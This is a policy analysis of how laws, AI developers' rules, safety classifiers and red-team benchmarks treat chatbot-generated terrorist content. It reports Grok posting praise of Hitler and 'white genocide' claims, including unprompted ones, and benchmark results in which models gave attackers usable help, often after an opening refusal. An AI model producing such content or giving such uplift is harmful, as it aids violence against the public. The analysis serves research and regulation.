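Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the reaction when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scanned conversations and might report threats to the police. Many people tell a chatbot things they would not tell anyone else. If they expect the police to read these conversations, some will stop, including people with violent thoughts who might have accepted help. A mistaken referral can also be dangerous, since it may send armed officers to the home of someone in a mental health crisis. Members of 764 and similar networks already make hoax emergency calls, and they could try to get the same result by typing threats into a chatbot under a victim's name.

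Whether an AI company should refer a user to the police also depends on the country. When GIFCT told the Russian government about the Odintsovo activation, it was reporting that footage was circulating, whereas a referral gives the police a particular person's words. An AI company that sent referrals to every government on the same terms could end up reporting dissidents. A company therefore needs its own test of serious violence and a way to refuse some police forces, even if it accepts referrals as a general practice.

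OpenAI has also made privacy arguments in the Tumbler Ridge litigation, citing British Columbia's privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications. Corley found the argument based on British Columbia's law vague and said that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Her ruling concerned court records about a dead user and doesn't settle when a company should report a living one. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported that, in a separate dispute, OpenAI has asked a court in British Columbia to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner for documents about the case.

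Outsiders cannot yet judge whether OpenAI refers too many or too few users to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations in the first half of 2026, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. It also lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the American clearinghouse for such cases, but gives no figure for users OpenAI referred to the police over violence. OpenAI could publish that number, and how many of the referrals the police considered justified, without identifying anyone.

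Canadian officials and OpenAI have reportedly discussed having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations before anyone contacts the police. Independent experts would have less reason than the company to protect its reputation, and they would know more about local services. But more strangers would read private conversations, most of which would probably be harmless.

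## Intent, authorship and legal duties

On 15 July 2025, a week after Grok began praising Hitler on X, two professors disagreed before an Australian tribunal about whether a chatbot can produce violent extremist content. X was challenging a March 2024 notice from the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, asking how the company dealt with terrorist and violent extremist material. According to The Guardian's *AI chatbot ‘MechaHitler’ could be making content considered violent extremism* (2025), X counted a Grok feature that adds context to posts as one of its tools against such material.

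Chris Berg, an economist testifying for X, argued that a language model has no intent, so whether its output is violent extremist content depends on the intent of the user who prompted it. Nicolas Suzor, a law professor testifying for the regulator, thought some of Grok's posts that week met the definitions of violent extremist content. In his view, people influence AI development "all the way down" and their choices reveal intent, as with Elon Musk's effort to stop Grok from being "woke".

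### An output nobody requested

Two months earlier, Grok had repeatedly mentioned "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions (The Irish Times, 2025). The phrase refers to a conspiracy theory popular on the violent far right. Those replies may not have been extreme enough to count as TVEC, but if one had praised the Christchurch attacker in reply to a question about baseball, it would not be violent extremist content by Berg's test, because the user had no extremist intent. The same words in a supporter's post would be. This result is odd because the company is most clearly responsible for an output when the user did nothing to cause it.

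Suzor's approach works better here, though how well depends on what went wrong. xAI blamed the "white genocide" replies on an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, which implies that somebody wanted Grok to raise the subject. The July posts are harder to attribute to anyone's intent. xAI apologised for 16 hours of them and blamed outdated code that had made Grok susceptible to extremist views in users' posts. Grok's published instructions included one not to "shy away from making politically incorrect claims", according to Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot Grok Doesn’t Glitch It Reflects X*. Whoever wrote that instruction wanted provocative answers, but did not necessarily want Grok to praise Hitler, as it did.

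Developers also shape a model through its training data. InDaily's *What the Grok drama reveals about AI training* (2025) gives the example of GPT-3. OpenAI trained it on Wikipedia up to six times more than on other sources because it considered Wikipedia higher quality. A developer that gave extra weight to an extremist forum would be partly to blame for what its model learned there, even if it only wanted examples of informal English. Lawyers would usually call this recklessness or negligence. Suzor's argument is therefore a good reason to hold developers responsible, but it doesn't show that they intended what their models write.

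### An output a user requested

Users provoked some of Grok's posts in July. Richard Hall reports in *Grok’s Nazi turn is the latest in a long line* that one user suggested sending "the Jews back home to Saturn" and Grok agreed. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *When AI goes full Nazi* describes the posts in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler" as obvious parodies that users had prompted.

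Berg's test is more useful in these cases because it separates a prankster from a recruiter. But under this test, if a safety researcher and a recruiter each obtained the same speech urging an attack, only the recruiter's copy would be violent extremist content. That distinction makes sense for a court deciding whether to punish a user, but it is much less helpful to a provider, which has to decide whether to generate the speech and rarely knows the user's intent.

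Suzor's argument would hold the developer responsible as well as the user, which seems fair if the model readily praised terrorists on request. It would be harsher on a developer that had trained its model to refuse, but whose safeguards a user got around after hours of trying. That training suggests the developer did not intend to produce the speech. A regulator could instead ask whether the developer had taken reasonable precautions.

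### What the tribunal decided

The tribunal ruled on a narrower question. According to eSafety's page about legal proceedings, the tribunal found that the Commissioner has the power to ask companies questions but must frame them by reference to the Basic Online Safety Expectations. Companies don't have to meet these government standards, but they can face penalties for failing to report on them. Neither intent nor Grok appears in eSafety's summary, and the tribunal could decide whether the Commissioner may ask questions without deciding whether a chatbot can produce violent extremist content. The ruling therefore does not appear to settle the dispute between Berg and Suzor.

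The eSafety Commissioner had already taken a position on intent when it published other companies' answers to the same set of notices. Its definition covered material that promotes or glorifies violent extremist ideologies "whether intentionally or unintentionally". In May 2024, two months after X received its notice, the government amended the Expectations to address generative AI, according to HSF Kramer's *Key online safety measures and status* (2025).

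Australian law does use intent elsewhere. In a separate case that July, about alleged online abuse of an adult, the tribunal had to consider whether the person who posted the material probably intended serious harm. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), indifference to the other person's feelings was not enough, and it mattered that the post did not tag its subject. That test would be hard to apply to an unprompted insult from a chatbot.

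### Australia

Australia's enforceable rules are in its industry codes and standards. eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), in force since December 2024, covers many websites and apps, including generative AI services. It defines pro-terror material as material that directly or indirectly encourages a terrorist act or gives instructions for one. Direct praise counts only if it carries a substantial risk of leading someone to commit a terrorist act. The definition also includes material that experts or officials have already verified as pro-terror. For example, eSafety worked with the Classification Board, which rates films and publications, to ban 13 terrorist manifestos, according to The Nightly's *eSafety commissioner Julie Inman Grant told by X harrowing Bondi massacre content*.

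None of these tests depends on the author's intent. The standard exempts material if its availability on the service can reasonably be seen as part of public discussion, public debate, entertainment or satire. That should protect a thriller with a convincing villain, but it's unclear how a private answer to a student could be part of public debate.

Private outputs count under the standard, because its duties apply when Australian users "solicit, access, generate, distribute or store" pro-terror material. A provider that learns that a user has generated a recruitment poster has to act even if the user never shared it. The duties fall on companies and depend on the kind of service:

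| Service | Main duties concerning pro-terror material |
|---|---|
| AI service that could generate the most heavily restricted material | Detect known material, including in users' inputs where necessary; remove pro-terror material and stop its generation once aware of it; close repeat offenders' accounts |
| AI service whose controls make that risk "immaterial" | Usually assess its own risk; further duties apply if the risk is moderate or high |
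| Company that supplies a model for other businesses to build into their services | Mainly give the regulator information when required |
| Platform that hosts other people's models | Require uploaders to take steps against misuse; act if it learns that people are using a model to generate such material |

This arrangement puts most of the burden on the company that offers a chatbot to the public, even if another company trained the model. The deployer can filter requests and close accounts, but it may not be able to correct a fault in the model. Responsibility is even harder to assign for open-weight models. If someone downloads a model and generates a manifesto at home, the manifesto is not part of the hosting platform's service, although the platform has to act if it learns about the misuse.

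The standard also requires AI services in the first row to alert the police or another enforcement body if they find pro-terror material that is evidence of a serious and immediate threat to someone's life or safety in Australia. If they find new pro-terror material, they must notify an organisation with counterterrorism expertise. This could alert bodies such as Tech Against Terrorism to generated propaganda before anyone posts it on a platform.

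There is some evidence that the rules have changed companies' behaviour. eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026) records that Hugging Face, the best-known host of open-weight models, now requires account holders to take steps to minimise the risk that people will use models to generate pro-terror or child abuse material. In January 2026 eSafety opened an investigation into xAI under the standard, but it concerned child abuse images made with Grok. The regulator can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million for breaches of its standards. After two breaches, it can also ask the Federal Court to ban a service that poses a significant risk to the community.

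A 2026 Federal Court ruling complicates Grok's position. X persuaded the court that the standard for messaging and similar services did not apply to it because X is a social media service with its own industry code. Information Age quotes Justice Elizabeth Raper as saying the law is "founded on these siloed characterisations" of online services. If other courts follow that reasoning, Grok's public replies on X could fall under the social media code, and its private answers in a separate app under the standard for websites and apps.

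Users have to consider the criminal law instead. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to access or possess violent extremist material online, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence depends partly on whether a reasonable person would think the material was intended to advance a cause and encourage violence. A defendant who obtained such material from a chatbot could therefore raise Berg's argument in court.

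### The United Kingdom

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 makes companies assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content, including content that amounts to a terrorism offence. A company that fails to do so can be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Parliament wrote the Act mainly for search engines and services on which users share content. Ofcom, the regulator, told companies in November 2024 that the Act can also cover chatbots, for example if users can share outputs with one another, publish chatbots they have made or use the chatbot to search several websites.

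A chatbot that talks to one user at a time, without searching the web, can fall outside the UK's Online Safety Act. In January 2026 Ofcom urgently contacted X and xAI about sexual images that people had reportedly made with Grok, according to an email in eSafety's *LOG 179 Document Set* (2026). The next month, the British government announced that it would extend the Act's illegal content duties to all chatbots, which would bring their private answers within the Act.

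Under the Act, a provider must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, including the mental element. If a bot or other automated tool generated the content, the provider considers the state of mind of the person who may be assumed to control the tool. This combines parts of both professors' arguments, because the test depends on a human's state of mind, but that human need not be the user.

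The provider still has to work out who controlled the chatbot. If a user carefully prompted it to write a call for attacks, the user is the obvious candidate. If Grok had posted the same call without a prompt, the obvious candidate would be xAI, and the provider would have to ask whether anyone there had intended to encourage terrorism or been reckless about it. If the post was an accident, there might have been neither intent nor recklessness. The post would then fall outside this offence, even if it was as dangerous as one written by a terrorist.

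A user who publishes generated text can commit the encouragement offences described earlier. The Terrorism Act 2000 also makes it an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, or to view it online, without a reasonable excuse. Someone who obtained a bomb recipe from a chatbot could commit this offence without showing the recipe to anyone.

It is less clear who would be criminally liable when a model that its developer intended for harmless purposes produces harmful content. Jonathan Hall, then the reviewer of terrorism legislation, raised this problem in a report to Parliament in July 2025. *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) quotes his description of a chatbot as a "wicked child", able to do harm but not legally responsible. On Character.ai, a site where users create personas, Hall had talked to a chatbot that posed as an Islamic State commander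 and tried to recruit him. He suggested that Britain might need a new offence of making or supplying a computer program "specifically designed to stir up hatred on the grounds of race, religion or sexuality".

The proposal avoids the question of machine intent by relying on the purpose of the person who made the program. It would fit a chatbot that a neo-Nazi group had trained to recruit teenagers, but the words "specifically designed" would probably exclude Grok and every other general-purpose chatbot. The offence also concerns hatred, which does not always accompany terrorism. A chatbot that praised school shooters and expressed equal contempt for everyone would probably escape it. The Islamic State commander chatbot might too, since Allen thinks someone created it as satire or to be edgy.

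Allen takes Hall's warning about terrorist chatbots seriously but finds little evidence that terrorists have built any. Users would also have to find one and keep talking to it. Allen questions Hall's argument that the popularity of sex chatbots is a warning about terrorist ones, because many people want romantic companions for reasons unrelated to extremism. A better reason for concern is that anyone can already easily make an extremist persona. Character.ai removed chatbots based on Disney characters after Disney threatened legal action over copyright, while many based on real extremists stayed online. This suggests that the site responds quickly when a legal threat is specific and credible.

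### The European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates models more than individual answers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning serious, large-scale risks, and can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) lists the code's four named risks as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation, so terrorism is not a separate category.

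The code still covers some terrorist uses. Testing whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent covers one kind of terrorist attack, and a developer's tests for manipulation might include attempts to radicalise users. A recruitment poster or a plan for a knife attack fits none of the four named risks. Under the code, developers should also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public security, but a developer could reasonably conclude that one knife attack is not systemic.

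Heath objects to this omission and wants AI regulators to set up units devoted to terrorism, with their own tests and permanent funding. These units would help most with cumulative harm. Millions of conversations with a recruiter persona might pose a systemic risk even though a single one does not, and a developer that examined only the four named risks could miss this one.

The EU's AI Act makes the developer responsible for managing a model's risks, whether users share its outputs or keep them private. The EU's AI Office can require access to the model and impose large fines. But a developer does not break these rules merely because its model produces an answer praising a bomber. The EU's Terrorist Content Online Regulation covers that answer only if someone makes it public. A user may still break national criminal law, and a company that hosts the published answer must obey any removal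 order.

### The United States

No federal law requires American AI companies to prevent their models from generating terrorist content. The government's voluntary AI risk framework doesn't mention terrorism. A bill in Congress, the Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, would require annual reports to Congress for six years on how terrorists use generative AI. As Heath points out, it would not require developers to test their models or do anything about the risks.

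The ban on material support for listed groups has the most severe penalties. An AI company could be liable for private outputs, because the crime is providing the service, but only if it knew that it was serving the group and that the group was listed or engaged in terrorism. A provider with millions of anonymous users does not usually know that one of them belongs to Islamic State. Its risk of liability would be much higher if its reviewers had identified such a user and left the account open.

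Victims can also sue companies for helping terrorists, but the Supreme Court made such suits harder to win in *Twitter v. Taamneh* in 2023. The family of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided Islamic State by failing to remove its content. The justices unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had provided the same service to everyone and had not consciously taken part in the attack. A chatbot provider could defend a general service on the same grounds, but its defence would be weaker if the chatbot had advised the attacker on his particular plan, and weaker still if an employee had read the conversation and done nothing.

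Platforms have another defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, although it does not protect against federal criminal charges. If a user uploads an AI-generated poster to Facebook, Meta can rely on Section 230 just as it could if the user had drawn the poster. The company whose model made the poster has a much weaker claim, because Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content it helped to create. An AI company might argue that the user supplied the ideas and the model merely arranged them. That argument is plausible when a chatbot corrects the spelling in a user's manifesto, but not when it writes ten pages from a one-line prompt.

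Under the First Amendment, the government can punish advocacy of violence only if the speaker intends to provoke imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to do so. Americans can therefore usually publish praise for a past bombing, whether or not a chatbot wrote it. But it is a federal crime to teach someone to make a bomb while intending that the information be used for a violent crime, or knowing that the recipient intends to use it for one. This law can apply to a private conversation, but a prosecutor would have to prove what a person or company knew or intended.

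Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that Character.ai's outputs were protected speech. If outputs are speech, an unprompted call for an attack would be incitement only if someone behind the chatbot had meant to provoke one.

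## How AI developers' rules categorise terrorism

AI companies set their own rules for what their models may write about terrorism where the law leaves them free to do so. These rules are much shorter than Meta's rules for Facebook. OpenAI's entire rule on terrorism, in its *Usage policies* (2026), is that people may not use its services for "terrorism or violence, including hate-based violence". Weapons, threats and illicit activities are separate items on the same list. The policies don't define terrorism or name any groups, and neither do the usage policies of OpenAI's main competitors.

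### What users may not do

Anthropic's more detailed *Usage Policy* bans inciting, facilitating or promoting violent extremism and terrorism, as well as giving "material support" to organisations or people associated with them. An earlier version banned depicting support for such organisations. Read literally, that would have stopped a novelist from writing a villain who supports one, even though the novelist gives it no support. The new wording resembles the American crime of supporting a listed foreign group, but Anthropic's rule is not based on a list.

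Anthropic's rules use the word "glorify" for graphic violence but not for terrorism, so users have to guess whether praising a past bombing counts as promoting terrorism. Some of its other rules also cover things terrorists do. The ban on impersonating organisations or media outlets to mislead people should cover a fake Islamic State newsletter, and the ban on getting around other platforms' safeguards should cover altering a propaganda video to avoid a hash match.

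Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that "facilitates violent extremism or terrorism". An earlier version banned "promoting or generating" such content. Google said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it was simplifying the language without changing enforcement. The new rule looks narrower, though, because a eulogy for a bomber clearly promotes terrorism but doesn't so clearly facilitate it. Presumably Google reads "facilitates" broadly, but a user couldn't tell that from the policy.

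The company behind Grok, formerly xAI, now publishes its rules as SpaceXSI. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) mentions terrorism only once, giving "pro-terrorist activities" as an example of critically harming human life or promoting such harm. Meta's policy for Llama 4, an open-weight model released in April 2025, listed violence and terrorism together as examples of unlawful activity.

Designation lists still affect these rules indirectly, because the companies also ban illegal uses. SpaceXSI, for example, prohibits generating content that is illegal in the relevant jurisdiction. The user in Belfast who wants a post supporting Palestine Action would probably break that rule, while the user in Dublin would not.

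Google has the broadest exemption. It may, at its discretion, make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. Anthropic exempts fiction from its impersonation rule, and journalism and content moderation from its surveillance rule, but its terrorism rule has no exemption. This matters more to a novelist whose villain makes a persuasive speech than to a historian of al-Qaeda, since describing a group doesn't promote it. Anthropic also lets vetted users apply for looser safeguards, and gives cybersecurity and the life sciences as examples. A similar programme for terrorism researchers would help with requests such as the 500 training posts.

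### How models should respond

Developers also publish documents that describe how the model itself should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids content that praises, endorses or aids extremist agendas that promote violence. It allows factual or critical discussion in contexts such as news, history and education. The rule has the document's highest level of authority, so a business that builds a product on OpenAI's models can't switch it off, even if the product is for training moderators.

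OpenAI illustrates the rule with several requests about Islamic State. The model should answer a plain question about the group but refuse to write a recruitment pamphlet, even with a disclaimer. Instead, it can explain how such pamphlets work and describe warning signs that someone is being radicalised. If a user is thinking of joining, the model should discourage them without lecturing.

Whether a quotation is allowed depends on its framing, much as it does on Facebook. If a user asks for an example of dehumanising propaganda, the model may quote a 1930s leaflet that called Jews parasites, as long as it labels the quotation as propaganda and explains the harm. OpenAI treats the same quotation as a violation if the model adds only that it was a common slogan at the time. This standard is strict, because the second answer also presents the words as historical.

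When a user's intent is unclear, Meta removes some posts by default, whereas OpenAI's model should usually assume good intentions and shouldn't question users about their purpose to decide whether to refuse. For example, it may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, but not if the user says the calculation is for buying explosives. A user could avoid the refusal by not mentioning the explosives, but OpenAI's reason for refusing is that helping after the user has declared an illicit purpose would implicitly endorse it.

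The *Model Spec* also lets a model translate, summarise or classify text that the user supplies, even if the result would ordinarily be disallowed. OpenAI's reasoning is that the user already has the material, and it lists content moderation as a legitimate use. This would support translating the railway bomber's manifesto, but the exception covers only what OpenAI calls restricted and sensitive content, and it is unclear whether extremist propaganda is either. The user's possession of the original is also not a sufficient reason to allow a translation, since a translation can reach new readers.

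OpenAI updated the *Model Spec* in August 2026, but none of the changes described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* concerned extremism. The company has used more specific language for images. As of August 2025, its *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* listed "glorifying terrorism or terrorist organizations" as an example of prohibited content.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets a few absolute limits, including on help with mass-casualty weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, but none on terrorism as such. For most other requests, Claude weighs costs and benefits, partly by imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message. This works well for questions about how Islamic State recruits, which students and journalists ask far more often than recruiters do. But it also makes it harder for outsiders to predict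 how the model will handle a borderline case, such as a eulogy for a militant.

### Categories for classifiers and benchmarks

General-purpose safety classifiers need a fixed set of labels, which often group terrorism with other harms. Meta's technical report on Llama 2, quoted in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), listed terrorism with theft and human trafficking under "illicit and criminal activities".

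MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, released AILuminate in December 2024 with 12 hazard categories. AILuminate put terrorism under violent crimes, alongside murder and kidnapping, and gave hate and indiscriminate weapons their own categories. Llama Guard 3, a classifier Meta released the same year, used a similar MLCommons scheme. Both would classify a request for help with a terrorist attack under violent crimes, a request for help with a chemical weapon under indiscriminate weapons, and an antisemitic rant under hate.

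Developers can use OpenAI's moderation tool to check text and images. After a September 2024 update, the tool had 13 categories, none of them for terrorism. It scores content separately for harassment, hate, illicit advice and violence, with subcategories for threats and graphic detail. An extremist text could score high in several of these categories or in none.

AIR 2024, a taxonomy that Yi Zeng, Kevin Klyman and colleagues built from eight government policies and 16 company policies, groups 314 specific risks into broader categories, including "Violence & Extremism". That category has separate headings for supporting malicious organised groups, celebrating suffering and depicting violence. *Unified Usage Policy*, which combines the rules of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, instead puts violence against groups in the same category as hate and harassment.

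### How the schemes compare with GIFCT's labels

The table compares these schemes with GIFCT's four behavioural labels and with the criterion of who produced the content. "Full" means the wording plainly covers the material under GIFCT's label. "Partial" means it covers only some of that material, or covers it only on a generous reading. The marks are judgements about wording, and a company may enforce more or less than it has written down.

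| Scheme | Glorification | Recruitment and instruction | Imminent credible threat | Graphic violence | Producer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies and *Model Spec* | Partial | Full | Full | Partial | None |
| Anthropic, usage policy | Partial | Full | Full | Partial | Partial |
| Google, prohibited use policy | Partial | Full | Full | None | None |
| Meta, Llama 4 policy | Partial | Full | Full | None | None |
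| SpaceXSI, acceptable use policy | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| AILuminate and Llama Guard 3 | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| OpenAI, moderation tool | Partial | Partial | Full | Full | None |
| AIR 2024 | Full | Full | Full | Full | Partial |

Almost all developers' rules cover glorification only partly, although it is GIFCT's most common label. OpenAI's *Model Spec* forbids praise for violent extremist agendas, but the poem about a school shooter doesn't praise an agenda. A classifier for violent crimes may catch a poem that endorses the shooting but could miss one that only admires the shooter.

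No developer has fully adopted the producer criterion, which classifies material by who made it. Anthropic's rules partly meet it because they cover support for organisations and impersonation of their media. AIR 2024 has a heading for malicious groups, but it concerns what an output does for a group rather than who made it. Most providers therefore lack a clear rule for imitations of a group's official material.

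Recruitment and instruction fit the categories in usage policies better than those in classifiers. As a result, a provider can ban recruitment in its policy and then buy a classifier that has no label for it.

### What happens when terrorism is split up

Suppose a user asks for a message inviting young men to spend a weekend in the woods with a neo-Nazi group. The message promises hiking, boxing, a shared meal and friends who will look after them. It uses no slurs and mentions no weapons or crimes, so separate classifiers for hate, weapons, violence and illicit advice could all pass it. A classifier with a recruitment category might catch the message if it recognised the group's name.

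Splitting terrorism across several rules can also cause a provider to miss text that shows weak signs of breaking each one. Suppose a text has a 30% chance of breaking each of four rules, and the provider blocks text only if the chance for at least one rule is above 50%. If the four chances were independent, the text would have a 76% chance of breaking at least one rule (1 − 0.7⁴), but the provider would let it through. In practice the chances are related, so the true figure would differ. A provider could combine the scores, but it would still need a way to tell extremist propaganda from other text, such as an angry post about a neighbour.

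Broad categories also make it harder to measure how well a model handles terrorism. If a model fails only on jihadist recruitment, a single score for violent crimes may barely change, because most of the test prompts concern other offences. Google's count of user reports about "dangerous content" had the same weakness. A provider that wants to send new propaganda to a specialist organisation also has to separate it from reports about bar fights and stolen guns.

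On the other hand, splitting terrorism across categories lets a provider apply the same rule to every ideology. A bomb recipe comes under weapons whether the user supports Islamic State, admires the Columbine attackers or has no cause. The provider doesn't have to decide whether the San Diego mosque attackers were nihilists or neo-Nazis. It also avoids copying the gaps in designation lists.

This consistency is more reliable for instructions than for propaganda. White supremacist texts often attack a race or religion, which a hate classifier can detect. A jihadist text about the joys of life in the caliphate may not insult anyone. A provider that relies on its hate category to catch propaganda could therefore miss more of one movement's material than another's, even though the rule is apparently neutral.

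### Severe-risk frameworks and system cards

A severe-risk framework sets out which dangerous capabilities would require an AI developer to strengthen its safeguards before training or releasing a model. In August 2026, Heath, who runs an AI safety company and does red-teaming for OpenAI and Anthropic, compared OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. None of the three treats terrorism and violent extremism as a distinct area of risk. OpenAI's mentions terrorists, but as people who might seek chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

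Heath also checked recent system cards, the reports that developers publish about a new model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 included extremism as a category in its tests of disallowed content. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mentioned it as a red-teaming scenario. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash had no similar language. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defined extremism in its card, so readers can't tell whether a good result applies to fans of school shooters or only to supporters of well-known groups.

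OpenAI has since released a more capable model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the model acts as an agent and receives harmful requests, such as for help planning a violent attack. Other tests use long conversations about violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent. The agent tests are relevant to terrorism because they involve planning similar to what investigators have found in real cases. The conversation tests are relevant because they could show whether the model recognises a user like the one who gradually turns a poem about a killer into his own farewell.

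According to the card, OpenAI tested the model's extra protections for users under 18 in six areas: eating disorders, age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, sexual content, emotional reliance, gore, and self-harm. Radicalisation is not one of them, although some recent attackers were 15 or 16. The general rule against extremist content still applies to teenagers. The tests for emotional reliance may also detect some of the behaviour that makes a recruiter persona effective, but a teenager can be persuaded by a chatbot's arguments for violence without being emotionally dependent on it.

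In the summary of its newer card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. It also raises its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, because of incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. A company can change such a rating when the evidence changes, but without a separate rating for extremist misuse, it has no equivalent to update when police find another attacker who used a chatbot.

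### Whether terrorism needs its own category

Heath argues for a separate category mainly because terrorism is connected to several risks at once, including weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. If specialists examine each risk separately, no one may consider how one group could combine them. He recommends regular red-teaming on terrorism and a system for AI companies, platforms and governments to collect, check and share intelligence about misuse. This intelligence would include signs that a hash can't record, such as the phrasing people use to get around a model's safeguards.

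GIFCT's *Artificial Intelligence Working Group Report* (2025) supports his point about how the risks connect. It divides the threats into mobilisation, radicalisation and recruitment. Mobilisation includes looking up weapons and tactics, planning an attack and rehearsing it in a simulation. Radicalisation includes mass-produced propaganda and chatbot personas that isolate a user and normalise violence. Recruitment includes using AI to identify vulnerable people and tailor messages to them. The working group considered AI-assisted planning of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks less likely than other uses but more damaging. Severe-risk frameworks therefore concentrate on a less likely use of AI.

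A defender of these frameworks would reply that they exist for harms on a scale that could justify delaying a model's release, and that helping to write a recruitment poster is far below that scale. The frameworks also measure capabilities. A company can test whether a model helps a novice make a nerve agent or break into a power grid, and the result is equally worrying whatever the novice's motive. "Terrorism" describes a person's motive, which a company can't measure in a model. Heath acknowledges that some terrorism scholars think AI hasn't meaningfully increased terrorist activity.

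That reply works well for weapons and cyberattacks but less well for radicalisation, where the relevant capability is persuasion. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its Preparedness Framework until April 2025, and has since handled it through its usage policies and other measures. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. A developer could test whether a model can shift people towards supporting violence, but a realistic experiment would risk radicalising the participants.

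A separate terrorism category is easier to justify in usage policies, classifiers and routine tests, where the harm doesn't have to be catastrophic. It would need a public definition, preferably based on what an output does, with a note of any group involved. Developers could add it without replacing the existing categories, because a text can have more than one label. A bomb recipe could stay under weapons and also count as terrorist instruction if the user mentioned an attack. The invitation to the woods, which no existing category fits, would also have a suitable label.

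## Tests of how models respond to extremist requests

A developer that gave terrorism its own category would also need to test its models on that category. In July, Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark and called it the first built specifically for terrorist and violent extremist misuse, although *XGUARD* had appeared a year earlier. The new benchmark covers more models and a wider range of activities than *XGUARD*.

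### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

The benchmark's pilot run graded nearly 2,500 text responses from 27 models. Twenty-three of the models were open-weight and four were closed, so users could reach those four only through the developer's own service. The testers asked single questions in English and didn't follow up or retry after a refusal. They sent requests in three versions, in which the user stated a harmful purpose, gave no particular purpose or claimed to be a researcher. They also ran web searches to see what a competent person could find in a similar time, and counted a response as "uplift" if it gave usable help beyond that.

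The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they opened with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content. According to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), 32% of all responses gave uplift. If none of the full refusals gave uplift, about a quarter of the remaining responses were no more useful than a web search.

DW introduces the result as applying to about one-third of chatbots, which is a different claim. Of the 27 models, 15 gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information.

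Refusal rates varied widely by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or obtaining firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection and about using AI agents to plan.

### Activities and types of content

These differences are visible because Tech Against Terrorism based its tests on what terrorists do. Its taxonomy lists about 150 ways to misuse AI, and the pilot tested 26 of them. A single score for violent crimes would have hidden the difference between how models responded to requests about explosives and requests about knives.

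*XGUARD* bases its prompts largely on what extremists publish. Its 3,840 prompts cover every combination of four formats (Facebook posts, Reddit posts, tweets and articles), five kinds of speaker, three subjects, four aims, two stated purposes and eight scenarios. The aims include recruitment and attack planning, but every prompt asks for something that could be posted, so *XGUARD* is better suited to measuring whether a model will write propaganda than whether it will help someone prepare an attack. The paper also acknowledges that prompts built from a template may not resemble what real users write.

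A test based on extremist activities includes requests that contain no extremist language. A question about communicating privately may mention no weapon, group or enemy, so a test based on types of content could easily leave it out. But dissidents and journalists' sources ask the same question, and always refusing it would deny them help. Some of the models' high compliance with requests about avoiding detection may therefore be reasonable, at least when the user hasn't mentioned an attack.

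### What counts as a failure

The earliest large test, West Point's *Generating Terror* (2024), shows how much the results depend on grading. Heath describes it as one of two earlier academic exercises on terrorism, along with *XGUARD*. The researchers collected 2,250 responses from five chatbots in the summer of 2023 by repeating only ten different requests many times. Half of the responses were relevant to the request, and the researchers counted all of these as successes for the extremist, however vague they were.

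That standard was too broad, because an accurate answer to some requests could be entirely proper. One asked about first aid for a gunshot wound, and another came from a supposed reporter who wanted to explain a recent attack to the public. The researchers also chose five of the ten requests from a group that had already drawn responses in a trial, which raised the overall rate. The other five, which asked for help more directly, succeeded 35% of the time.

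The study's most useful finding may be that three of the five chatbots used the same underlying model, GPT-4, but gave relevant responses at different rates, ranging from 38% to 75%. The filters and instructions that a company adds to a model can evidently matter as much as the model itself, so testing the model alone may not predict how a product built on it will behave.

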